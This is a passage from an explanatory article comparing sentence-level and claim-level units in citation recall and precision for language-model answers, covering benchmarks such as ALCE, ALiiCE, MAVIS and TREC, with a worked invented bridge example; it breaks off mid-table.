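# Sentence-Level and Claim-Level Units in Citation Precision and Recall

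## What are citation recall and precision, and what is a unit?

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well the citations in a text support what it says. Researchers apply them mainly to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite their sources as they write. Recall is the share of the text that its cited sources support, and precision is the share of the citations that help support the text. Computing either measure requires choosing a unit, which is the piece of the answer that gets one verdict on support. The main choice is between a whole sentence and a single assertion inside it. The same answer with the same citations can score differently depending on the unit.

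Most systems of this kind use in-line citations, which are markers, usually numbers or links, placed directly after the text they support. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found in-line citations in 62% of them. Other systems print a separate list of references or include verbatim quotations in the answer. In 64% of the papers, a model could attach several citations to one claim, so several sources can jointly support a sentence or interfere with one another.

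### When a source supports a statement

Citation recall and precision both rely on entailment, meaning that a source text, taken alone, establishes that a statement is true. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) treat the cited passages as a premise and the model's sentence as a hypothesis, and ask whether the sentence is true "based solely" on the passages. Because the test considers only the cited passages, a well-known fact fails if they don't mention it, and a false statement passes if they contain the same mistake.

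*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which later work on citations has adopted. A system produces a statement *s* and points to *P*, some part of a body of documents. The statement is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

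Sentences can seldom be understood on their own, so the definition applies the test to what a sentence means in its context. To check "He was 25 years old" against a source, a reader must know who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the sentence means that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and this is the statement to test. Likewise, anyone extracting a claim from a sentence that begins with "it" has to replace the pronoun with what it refers to.

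Annotators mark a text as attributable only if all of its information follows from the source, so changing one small detail is enough to make it fail. The standard allows some inference. For example, a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes can support the statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. Rashkin and colleagues count this among the difficult cases because the reader has to add the numbers and already know which three films make up the trilogy. They leave the quality of the source to other measures.

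In that study, five people judged each example. Modern evaluations are large enough that the judge is usually another language model working from written instructions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers backed by verbatim quotes, instructs the judge to treat the quote as the only evidence and use no outside knowledge. The judge then picks one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. If the quote contradicts any point, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the quote supports other points. A judge that cannot decide between two verdicts must choose the one that gives less credit, though another team could reasonably adopt the opposite rule.

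A citation score depends on the judge as well as the text, and differences between judges are large enough to obscure differences in citation quality. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges on the same answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 pairs with human labels, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported pairs and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and rejected 97%.

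### The two measures

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines both measures for search engines that write their own answers. Citation recall is the proportion of statements needing verification that are fully supported by their citations. Nearly every statement counts as needing verification, including "The Pope is Catholic"; the exceptions are the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. Citation precision is the proportion of citations that support the statements they accompany.

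Neither number means much without the other. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall, and its precision would collapse because most of those pages are irrelevant. A system that wrote twenty sentences and attached one good citation to one of them would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, citation F1:

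F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. The twenty-sentence answer gets an F1 of just under 10%, whereas an ordinary average would be 52.5%.

Human annotators applied these definitions to four commercial engines in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Liu and colleagues divided each answer into sentences and assigned to each sentence every citation inside it. They acknowledged that this is a simplification. The sentence "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic", contains two claims that a reader could check independently. A citation that follows two statements may cover both or only the second.

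Newer evaluations often count claims instead of sentences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which the judge first lists the claims in each section of a report, along with their citations. Recall is the proportion of claims that their citations fully support, and precision is the proportion of citations that fully or partly support their claim. A reported "citation recall of 80%" could therefore refer to sentences or to claims, and the two figures are not comparable.

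### Research agents and rewards

Developers now use these scores to train systems as well as to rank finished ones. Most of these systems are deep research agents, which are language models that search repeatedly, read sources and write a long cited report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce such an agent to three tools, which search the web, fetch a page and stop the process. The agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of evidence, then writes the report from it. A deep search agent has the same tools but looks for a particular fact, whereas a deep research agent has to reconcile many sources in one structured text. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, make citing a separate action, so at any step the model can think, call a tool, cite or answer.

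In reinforcement learning, such an agent attempts a task, a scoring function turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that this requires no expert demonstrations, only a task, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare the model's answer with it. A long report has no single reference answer, so a judge has to score it. In the system that Shao and colleagues built, the judge gives each criterion a 0, 0.5 or 1, a weighted average of these becomes the main part of the reward, and the algorithm compares several responses to the same question. The part of a reward that scores citations is the citation reward, and the model learns to produce whatever it counts. Training would also reinforce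 the judge's biases. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* and found that judges of similar overall accuracy could still differ widely in how often they accepted bad citations or rejected good ones.

### The bridge passage

The differences between scoring rules are easiest to see on one short text. The following passage about a bridge is an invention, and so are its five sources:

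> The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million [1]. It carries six road lanes and two railway tracks [2][3]. A Leeds firm designed it [4][5]. Traffic has doubled since 1990.

| Sentence | Claims it contains | What its cited sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The bridge opened in 1932. The bridge cost £4 million. | Source 1 gives only the year. |
| S2 | The bridge carries six road lanes. The bridge carries two railway tracks. | Source 2 gives only the lanes, source 3 only the tracks. |
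| S3 | A Leeds firm designed the bridge. | Source 4 says so. Source 5 discusses only paint. |
| S4 | Traffic on the bridge has doubled since 1990. | The sentence has no citation. |

The passage has four sentences, six claims and five citations. S1 has partial support because its source establishes only part of what the sentence says. The support for S2 is split between two places. S3 has one citation too many (over-citation), and S4 lacks a citation that a reader would want.

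### Three choices that are easy to confuse

To score this passage, an evaluator first has to decide how to divide the answer, how much source text each citation points to, and which citations count for which part of the answer. People use "granularity" for more than one of these choices, although each can vary independently.

If the **unit of the answer** is the sentence, S1 is one unit, and if it is the claim, S1 is two. The unit can also be a cited span, which is text that the writing model marks as covered by a citation. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, *Citations*, "the grass is green" and "the sky is blue" are separate spans within one sentence, each with its own citation. Units can also be larger than a sentence. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge a model's whole output at once, reasoning that one unsupported stretch makes the whole output unattributable.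 A paper's terms don't reliably show which unit it uses. Goo and colleagues and *Verifiable by Construction* both use "claim" to mean a sentence.

Source passages vary in size. Source 1 might be a book about the bridge, a page of that book or a single line. The size affects how much text a judge or a reader has to read, but not the number of units in the answer. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the papers cite whole documents, 40% paragraphs and 12% sentences. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages, partly because people can check them more easily than the entire web pages that commercial systems cited. In its developer guide, OpenAI calls the piece of source text the "citable unit", a term that is easy to confuse with the unit of the answer. For most systems, OpenAI recommends blocks or chunks over whole documents or line ranges.

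Citing very small source passages can make citations worse. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave four models the same documents in chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation F1 was lowest for the smallest chunks and usually peaked at four to eight sentences. Moving from the smallest chunks to the best size raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. This is probably because a fact can span more than one sentence. If a person is named in one sentence and "he" is described as someone's son in the next, neither sentence is sufficient evidence alone. The result concerns how to divide sources, so it gives no reason to prefer sentences to claims when dividing up the answer.

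Two commercial interfaces combine these first two choices differently. Anthropic's citations link a span of the answer to particular sentences of a plain-text document. Google's documentation for answers based on web search describes links from a span of the answer, with its start and end marked, to a whole web page. The term "cited text" means words from the source in Anthropic's interface but words from the answer in Google's sample code.

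Liu and colleagues illustrate their rule for linking citations to units with a sentence saying that blueberries, cherries and grapes grow on trees, which has a citation marker after each fruit and a fourth at the end. All four citations belong to the sentence. When claims are the unit, the simplest equivalent is for every claim to inherit all the citations of the sentence it was extracted from. In S2, the claims about lanes and tracks would then each carry sources 2 and 3. A stricter rule would have to match each claim with its own source, and the position of the markers in S2 doesn't help with this because both are at the end of the sentence.

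The linking rule must also specify whether the judge reads the sources together or one at a time. Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a sentence and test the sentence against the combined text. Goo and colleagues pair the sentence with each cited passage separately. The choice matters a great deal for S2 because its two sources contain the whole sentence only when combined.

Where a model puts its citation markers can distort scores under any of these rules. One template in OpenAI's guide puts citations at the end of the paragraph, or in-line if the paragraph is long, while another puts them at the end of the supported sentence. If a scoring rule credits each sentence only with the markers inside it, most sentences from a model that follows the first template will appear to have no source.

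## How does checking by whole sentence work?

In 2023 Gao and colleagues automated sentence-level checking. Their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), gives a system a question and a large collection of texts. The system retrieves passages and writes an answer with citations in square brackets, and a program scores the answer for fluency, correctness and citation quality. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 reuse or adapt its citation metrics.

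ALCE has 3,000 questions, 1,000 from each of three older datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers, ELI5 contains "why" and "how" questions from a Reddit forum, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists. The sources come from Wikipedia for ASQA and QAMPARI, and from a filtered web crawl for ELI5.

### Preparing the answer and its sources

The program first splits the answer into sentences. Each sentence is one unit and keeps its citations. QAMPARI answers are lists, so each list item is a unit instead. Gao and colleagues treat every sentence as needing a citation. They acknowledge that a model may write a sentence that doesn't need one, such as "I'm happy to help", but they found that almost all sentences contained information worth citing.

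Context windows were small in 2023, but the source passages were only 100 words long, so three to five fit in most of the models tested. A hundred words is about five sentences, within the range where Wang and colleagues later found citation quality to be highest. Each sentence may have at most three citations, because more usually did not help.

The judge is TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Its developers started from the language model T5 and trained it on six datasets of labelled text pairs, including some for fact-checking and paraphrase recognition. The model receives the cited passages, each under its title, as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, but not the question or the rest of the answer. It outputs 1 if the passages entail the sentence and 0 otherwise, with no score for partial support.

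### The formulas

Let *s* be a sentence, *C* the set of passages cited for it, and φ(premise, hypothesis) the output of the entailment model. The citation recall of the sentence is:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

The recall of the answer is the average over its sentences. No single passage has to support the whole sentence alone.

Precision takes more work, because a passage can be useful without supporting the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues call a citation *c* irrelevant only if it meets both of these conditions:

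(a) φ(*c*, *s*) = 0: the passage alone does not support the sentence.

(b) φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1: the other passages support the sentence without it.

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it has a precision of 0. The answer's precision is the average over its citations. A sentence with three citations requires at most seven calls to the entailment model: one for the pooled passages, three for the individual passages, and three for the pairs that remain when one passage is left out.

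Without the requirement that recall be 1, citations to unrelated pages could have a precision of 1. Suppose a sentence has two such citations and no others. Removing one leaves the other, which does not support the sentence either, so condition (b) fails and neither citation counts as irrelevant. However, the requirement also means that a single unsupported detail removes the credit for every citation in the sentence, including those that support the rest of it.

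Because of condition (a), two passages that each support the whole sentence both count as precise citations, even though one is redundant. Gao and colleagues chose this deliberately, because human writers often cite several sources to add credibility and readers may want more than one source for something like medical advice.

Under these rules, recall and precision are always equal when every sentence has exactly one citation, because the citation is precise if and only if its sentence is supported. For example, Gao and colleagues tested one system that wrote its answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Its recall and precision were both 26.7% on ASQA and both 15.5% on ELI5.

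### The bridge passage under ALCE

| Sentence | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| S1: opening year and cost [1] | 0. Source 1 gives the year but not the cost. | Source 1: 0, because the sentence has a recall of 0. |
| S2: lanes and tracks [2][3] | 1. The two sources together contain both facts. | Source 2: 1. Source 3: 1. Neither is sufficient alone, but the sentence loses its support if either is removed. |
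| S3: the Leeds firm [4][5] | 1. Source 4 names the firm. | Source 4: 1, because it supports the sentence alone. Source 5: 0, because it is only about paint and source 4 is sufficient without it. |
| S4: traffic since 1990 | 0. The sentence has no citation. | There is no citation to score. |

Two of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 2/4 = 0.50. Three of the five citations are precise, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60, and citation F1 is about 0.55. S1 and S4 both have a recall of 0, although a reader could confirm half of S1 from its citation and none of S4. S4 doesn't affect precision because it has no citations.

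These verdicts assume that the judge interprets "it" correctly in S2 and S3. For S2, TRUE's input would contain only "It carries six road lanes and two railway tracks" and the two sources, so the model would have to treat "it" as the bridge.

### How well the scores matched human judgement in 2023

To validate the program, Gao and colleagues hired annotators to judge answers by ChatGPT and the smaller Vicuna-13B to questions from ASQA and ELI5. For recall, an annotator saw the question, a sentence and all its cited passages, and decided whether the passages fully supported the sentence. For precision, the annotator saw one passage at a time and chose full, partial or no support. A citation counted as precise if its sentence had full support and the passage gave at least partial support.

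Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the program and the annotators was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The program matched the annotators' verdicts in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement was lower for precision partly because TRUE cannot detect partial support, so the program marks some useful citations as irrelevant.

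The annotators and the program agreed much more closely on averages than on individual verdicts, because errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. For ChatGPT on ASQA, annotators found a recall of 74.7% and the program 75.3%. Across both models and both datasets, human and automatic scores differed by no more than 2.2 percentage points, except for a version of ChatGPT that used the automatic recall score to choose among its own answers. ALCE was therefore fairly good for comparing systems over many questions, but weaker for deciding whether a particular sentence had support.

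*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of metric on newer answers and found a weaker match. Annotators rated the citations of each statement from 1 to 5. Recall from a T5 entailment model had a correlation with these ratings of 0.409 for single statements and 0.223 for whole answers. When GPT-4o was the judge instead, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.526. The ratings also took account of redundancy and source credibility, which entailment does not measure. Both metrics had this limitation, but the GPT-4o metric still matched the ratings much more closely.

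### Copying the source

A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a retrieved passage. On ASQA, Gao and colleagues returned the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited it, and recall and precision were both 99.4%. When they returned only the first two sentences of that passage, both scores were 98.7%.

ALCE's other measures showed this problem, which the citation scores alone would not have revealed. Fluency compares the overall style of the answers with that of human answers. The copied passages scored only 20.8, against 66.6 for ChatGPT, mainly because they were unnaturally long. The two-sentence extracts had normal fluency (67.2) but contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Citation scores therefore need to be paired with a measure that rewards answering the question.

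### Sentence scoring in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the 2023 procedure unchanged. *FineRef* (2026), which trains models to correct their own citation errors, reports ALCE's citation F1 on ASQA and ELI5, computed with the same 11-billion-parameter entailment model. Others keep the sentence as the unit but replace the entailment model with a general-purpose language model, which can read longer sources, interpret images and give more than two verdicts.

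*MMLONGCITE* (Zhou, Tang et al., 2025) scores models that read long collections of images, text and video frames. The benchmark has 2,280 examples with up to 128,000 tokens of context, and GPT-5.2 is the judge. Recall follows ALCE, so a sentence scores 1 if its cited sources together support all its points. Precision is stricter than in ALCE, because a citation counts only if the cited sources together support the sentence and no longer do so when that citation is removed.

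The bridge passage again scores 0.50 for recall and 0.60 for precision, but the two rules would give different precision scores if source 5 also named the Leeds firm. Under ALCE, both citations in S3 would be precise, and precision would rise to 4/5 = 0.80. Under the stricter rule, neither would be necessary, because each could replace the other, so precision would fall to 2/5 = 0.40 even though the evidence had improved. The stricter rule does match the models' instructions, which were to cite only the smallest sufficient set of sources.

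Zhou and colleagues also tested the limit of three citations per sentence, which they took from ALCE, by allowing two models 1, 3, 5 or 10. The weaker model's F1 ranged from 27.3% to 30.4% and the stronger model's from 54.3% to 56.7%, so the limit had little effect on the scores and didn't change the models' ranking. On 160 cases, the judge's citation scores had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with the average scores of three human annotators. Agreement was slightly higher for recall than for precision, as in ALCE.

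*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) evaluates long answers to questions about a picture, where the answers cite both texts and images. GPT-4.1 is instructed to list the subclaims in a sentence, check each against the source, and then score the whole sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. The sentence is still the unit, even though GPT-4.1 checks individual claims. Recall is the average score when GPT-4.1 reads all of a sentence's sources together. For precision, GPT-4.1 scores the sentence against each source separately, and these scores are averaged first within each sentence and then across sentences.

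For the bridge passage, recall is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. Precision is 0.5 for each of the first three sentences. S4 has no citations, so the formula would divide by zero. The answer's precision is 0.50 if the program skips S4 and 0.375 if it counts S4 as 0. Song and colleagues had annotators score 600 answers, and these scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.903 for recall and 0.803 for precision.

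Human assessors also work by the sentence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups submit systems for a common evaluation. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 contest for systems that retrieve documents and write cited answers. Assessors rated each sentence as having full, partial or no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and read only the first source cited for it. In the 2024 contest, a sentence could have up to 20 citations, and reading them all would have meant covering fewer questions, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025).

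This shortcut makes the order of the citations matter. In S2, the assessor would read source 2, find support only for the lanes, and give half credit, although source 3 supports the rest. In S3, swapping the two citations would change the verdict from full support to none.

| Rule | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| MMLongCite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
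| MAVIS | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.50 (skipping S4) |
| TREC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The columns for S1 to S4 show each sentence's credit towards recall. All four rules use the sentence as their unit, but they produce two different values for recall and three for precision. TREC and ALCE have the same recall because TREC gives S1 credit that ALCE withholds, but gives S2 less credit than ALCE does because nobody reads source 3 under TREC's rule.

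### The case for the sentence

Ordinary software can split a text into sentences without a language model, and two evaluators who use the same software will get the same units. TREC avoids this step by requiring participants to submit answers already divided into sentences. Either way, the number of units is fixed before anyone judges support, so a change in recall has to come from the answer or the judge.

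Checking by whole sentence also matches how readers verify citations. Zhou et al. and Song et al. both instruct models to put citations at the end of each sentence, so a reader naturally compares the source with that sentence. If a sentence fails the check, an editor can find it in the text and correct it.

Finally, the judge receives the writer's own words. Extracting claims requires another model to rewrite the text, and that model can make mistakes. Gao and colleagues used a language model to extract claims from the human reference answers in ELI5, though they did so to measure correctness rather than to check citations. They inspected 120 of these claims and found 8 that were irrelevant to the question or unfaithful to the answer. At the same error rate, about 7% of the claims used in a citation score would be faulty before the judge checked them against any source.

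Checking each sentence as written also leaves pronouns unresolved, a drawback that Xu and colleagues point out. Showing the judge the whole answer would help without rewriting anything, but the judge would have more text to read.

The more serious objection is that sentence boundaries are partly a matter of style. If the writer of the bridge passage had split S1 into "The bridge opened in 1932 [1]. It cost £4 million [1].", the facts and sources would be the same, but under ALCE's rules recall would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 (3/5) and precision from 0.60 to 0.67 (4/6).

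## How does checking by extracted claim work?

Splitting S1 into two sentences raises its score under ALCE because one failed unit becomes one supported and one unsupported unit. An evaluator who extracts claims before checking them gets the same two claims from both versions, so the scores stay the same. Extracting claims first takes more steps, however, because a program has to extract the claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, attach citations to it, find the relevant part of each source, judge whether the source supports the claim, and combine the verdicts. Methods differ most in how they attach citations, and this step can change the scores even if everyone agrees on the claims and what the sources contain.

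### Extracting and rewriting the claims

Most methods leave extraction to a language model. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) presents MiRAGE, a framework for scoring reports that cite text, images, audio or video. Its extraction model reads one sentence at a time and lists the claims in it. *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations* (Cao and Wang, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 in the same way on answers that can have citations in the middle of a sentence. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to cite documents from memory, uses GPT-4.1 to extract the claims from the whole answer at once.

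The model usually rewrites the claims so that each one makes sense alone. S2 becomes "The bridge carries six road lanes" and "The bridge carries two railway tracks", so the judge doesn't have to work out what "it" refers to.

### Attaching citations to the claims

Martin and colleagues use inheritance, meaning that every claim receives all the citations of the sentence it came from. The rule is easy to program and requires no guessing about what the writer meant. It is also lenient, because a claim passes if any of the sentence's sources supports it, even if the writer cited that source after a different claim.

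When each claim inherits all of its sentence's citations, scores can be much lower if an evaluator also scores each claim–citation pair. A sentence with three claims and three citations produces nine pairs. If each source supports only one claim, and a different one in each case, every claim has support and every source is useful, but only three of the nine pairs count as supported. Martin and colleagues avoid this effect by averaging over claims rather than pairs.

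The alternative is to match citations to claims by the position of the markers. Cao and Wang first ask GPT-3.5 for the shortest stretch of the original sentence that expresses the claim, then give the claim the citation nearest to that stretch. If two citations are equally near, they choose the one after the stretch, on the assumption that writers cite a fact after stating it. Each claim receives only one citation, so the program never tests a second source placed next to the first.

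*ALiiCE* (2024) also relies on position, but it starts from the citation markers and identifies which part of the sentence belongs to each group of them. It doesn't split a sentence that has only one group of markers, however many claims the sentence contains.

Huang and colleagues have the extraction model link each claim to its source as it extracts the claim. A model can use grammar, position and meaning together, and the citations in this study are document titles, which may hint at what each document covers. But the links depend on the model used, and another model might produce different ones. This probably mattered little in their experiments, where most claims seem to have had a single citation. As with ALCE, precision and recall are equal when every unit has exactly one citation, and for the largest model they trained with their main method, the two differed by only 0.4 percentage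 points on both ASQA and ELI5.

S2 shows how the rules differ. The second column has both markers at the end of the sentence, as in the original passage. In the third, each marker follows its own clause: "It carries six road lanes [2] and two railway tracks [3]."

| Rule | Both markers at the end | Each marker after its clause |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance (Martin and colleagues) | Lanes: 2 and 3. Tracks: 2 and 3. | Lanes: 2 and 3. Tracks: 2 and 3. |
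| Nearest marker (Cao and Wang) | Lanes: 2. Tracks: 2. | Lanes: 2. Tracks: 3. |
| One unit per group of markers (*ALiiCE*) | Whole sentence: 2 and 3. | Lanes: 2. Tracks: 3. |
| Pairs chosen by a model (Huang and colleagues) | Depends on the model. | Probably lanes: 2, tracks: 3. |

The nearest-marker rule makes a mistake in the second column if source 2 counts as nearer than source 3, because the claim about tracks then loses its only supporting source.

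### Splitting a sentence at its markers

*ALiiCE* divides sentences with a dependency tree, which represents grammar by placing each word under the word it depends on. Its main example is a version of the sentence about cups that Liu and colleagues used: "Cups can be made of glass [1] or plastic [2][3]." In the tree, "made" is at the top, "of" is below it, and "glass" is below "of". The word "plastic" is below "glass", because the parser treats the second item in a list as dependent on the first. The program then works as follows:

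1. It removes the markers and builds the tree with spaCy, an open-source language toolkit.
2. It matches each group of markers to the nearest word, preferring the word before the group. Here [1] goes to "glass" and [2][3] to "plastic".
3. It finds the lowest point in the tree that has both matched words at or below it, called their lowest common ancestor. Here this is "glass" itself.
4. For [1], it cuts off the branch that starts at "plastic", which leaves "Cups can be made of glass". For [2][3], it puts the "plastic" branch in place of the "glass" branch, which gives "Cups can be made of plastic".

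Sometimes the common ancestor is a third word, as in a sentence that gives the date Queen Victoria came to the throne in one clause and the date for Queen Anne in another. The program then removes the later branch to get the first claim and keeps only that branch to get the second.

*ALiiCE* then applies ALCE's rules for recall and precision to each claim and its group of markers, using the same entailment model, TRUE.

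This method needs no language model to write the claims, but it also does no rewriting, so "It carries two railway tracks" would reach the judge with its pronoun unresolved. The extracted claims can also be untidy. In one example, about two characters who die in a plane crash, the first claim ends with a stray "and".

Badly worded claims rarely affected the verdicts. The researchers had GPT-3.5 correct every claim by comparing it with the original sentence, then ran the entailment model again. The verdict stayed the same for 1,930 of 1,935 claims on ASQA and 3,891 of 3,923 on ELI5, more than 99% on each. In one faulty claim, "Other radiological signs of fetal death include gas Deuel's halo sign", the parser had wrongly kept the word "gas". The check covers only the wording of the claims. GPT-3.5's task was to delete parts that made no sense, so a unit that contained two sensible claims would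 still contain both.

### Different scores for the same answers

*ALiiCE* and ALCE can both score the same answer, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the unit while keeping the same judge. The results below cover only answers with citations in the middle of a sentence. Each model received five passages per question.

| Model and dataset | Recall, *ALiiCE* | Recall, ALCE | Precision, *ALiiCE* | Precision, ALCE |
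|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ASQA | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4, ASQA | 69.3 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ASQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 57.9 |
| GPT-3.5, ELI5 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4, ELI5 | 40.5 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELI5 | 41.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 39.7 |

In all 14 combinations of model, settings and dataset, *ALiiCE* gave recall 0.5 to 8.0 percentage points lower and precision 2.7 to 13.0 points higher.

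Recall is lower partly because each claim is checked only against its own citations. Suppose the writer of the bridge passage had swapped two markers and written "six road lanes [3] and two railway tracks [2]". ALCE would join the two sources, find both facts and give the sentence a recall of 1. Under ALiiCE, both claims would fail, and a reader who followed either marker would not find the fact it was cited for.

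Precision is higher for two reasons. An unsupported detail makes only the citations attached to its own claim imprecise, while under ALCE it makes every citation in the sentence imprecise. ALCE can also mistake a useful citation for an irrelevant one. If source 2 listed both the lanes and the tracks, it would support all of S2 alone. Source 3, which has only the tracks, would not, so ALCE would count it as irrelevant even if the writer had placed it directly after "two railway tracks". *ALiiCE* compares source 3 with the claim about tracks and counts it as precise. *ALiiCE* reports a case of this kind in GPT-3.5's answers. The change of unit is a better explanation than the "higher decision threshold" that *ALiiCE* attributes to its method, because a stricter judge would lower both scores.

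Three annotators also extracted claims from these answers by hand and judged the citations. On ASQA, Cohen's kappa between the program and the annotators averaged 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision. Both values are higher than ALCE's in 2023, although that study used different answers and annotators. Citations with high scores were not always useful. One sentence gave the dates when a movie began filming and was released, with the same source cited after each. Its recall and precision were both 1, but the annotators judged that the repeated marker did not help the reader.

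### How often markers appear inside sentences

Rules that use the position of citation markers make a difference only if writers put the markers in informative places, as human writers often do. Cao and Wang examined 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and found citations inside sentences in 85% of them, with a higher share among the most viewed articles. In the 10,000 paragraphs selected for their SCIFI dataset, about 30% of these citations were not next to punctuation, so splitting sentences at commas would not separate all the claims.

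The language models tested in 2024 did this much less often. The *ALiiCE* prompt included an instruction to cite directly after each fact, with the cups sentence as an example, but only 7.5% to 30.2% of answers to ASQA questions and 8.0% to 23.0% of answers to ELI5 questions had citations at more than one position in a sentence. In the remaining answers, *ALiiCE* has nothing to split, so it is effectively a sentence-level check.

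Training can change where a model puts its citation markers without making the citations more accurate. Cao and Wang fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on paragraphs from SCIFI, using two ways of fitting long sources into the prompt. Citations inside sentences rose from about 0.1 per sentence to between 0.6 and 0.7. The score for whether sources supported their claims rose by 1.5 points with one method and fell by 0.9 with the other. Llama2-13B improved more, by 14.2 and 7.9 points. A marker in the middle of a sentence links its source to a more specific claim, and a model can learn to place such markers faster than it learns to cite sources that support those claims.

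### Finding the evidence and combining the verdicts

ALCE's passages are short enough for its judge to read in full. Other systems cite whole documents, which are too long for an entailment model designed for short texts to process at once. Cao and Wang split each document into chunks of 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, compare the claim with every chunk and keep the highest score. Huang and colleagues use chunks of 512 tokens, retrieve the most relevant ones and count a citation as correct if any of these supports the claim. Both methods can reject a good citation when the evidence is spread over two chunks. The second can also fail if retrieval picks the wrong chunks.

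The same problem arises when evidence is spread over several documents. Standard MiRAGE compares a claim with all its cited sources together. Martin and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation, which compares the claim with one source at a time and keeps the best result. If a report gave the total length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy and cited a separate page for each film, this version would reject the claim because no single page supports the total. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this version cannot assess conclusions drawn from several sources.

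Claim-level recall is the average verdict over all claims, so sentences with more claims get more weight. In the bridge passage, S2 counts twice as much as S3, whereas ALCE weights them equally. Huang and colleagues define precision as the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Under inheritance, one citation can belong to several claims, so the natural equivalent is the share of claim–citation pairs in which the source supports the claim.

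Martin and colleagues use "citation precision" for the share of a report's claims that are supported by the sources cited for them, which most other researchers call citation recall. Their "citation recall" is measured against a separate list of claims that a good report should contain. It is the share of those claims that the report states in a sentence citing a supporting source. A report whose citations support every claim it makes could still score poorly on this measure because it left out important facts.

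### The bridge passage, claim by claim

Under inheritance, the six claims in the bridge passage produce eight claim–citation pairs:

| Claim | Inherited sources | Supported? | Supported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The bridge cost £4 million. | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |
| The bridge carries six road lanes. | 2, 3 | Yes, by source 2 | 1 of 2 |
| The bridge carries two railway tracks. | 2, 3 | Yes, by source 3 | 1 of 2 |
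| A Leeds firm designed the bridge. | 4, 5 | Yes, by source 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Traffic on the bridge has doubled since 1990. | None | No | No pairs |

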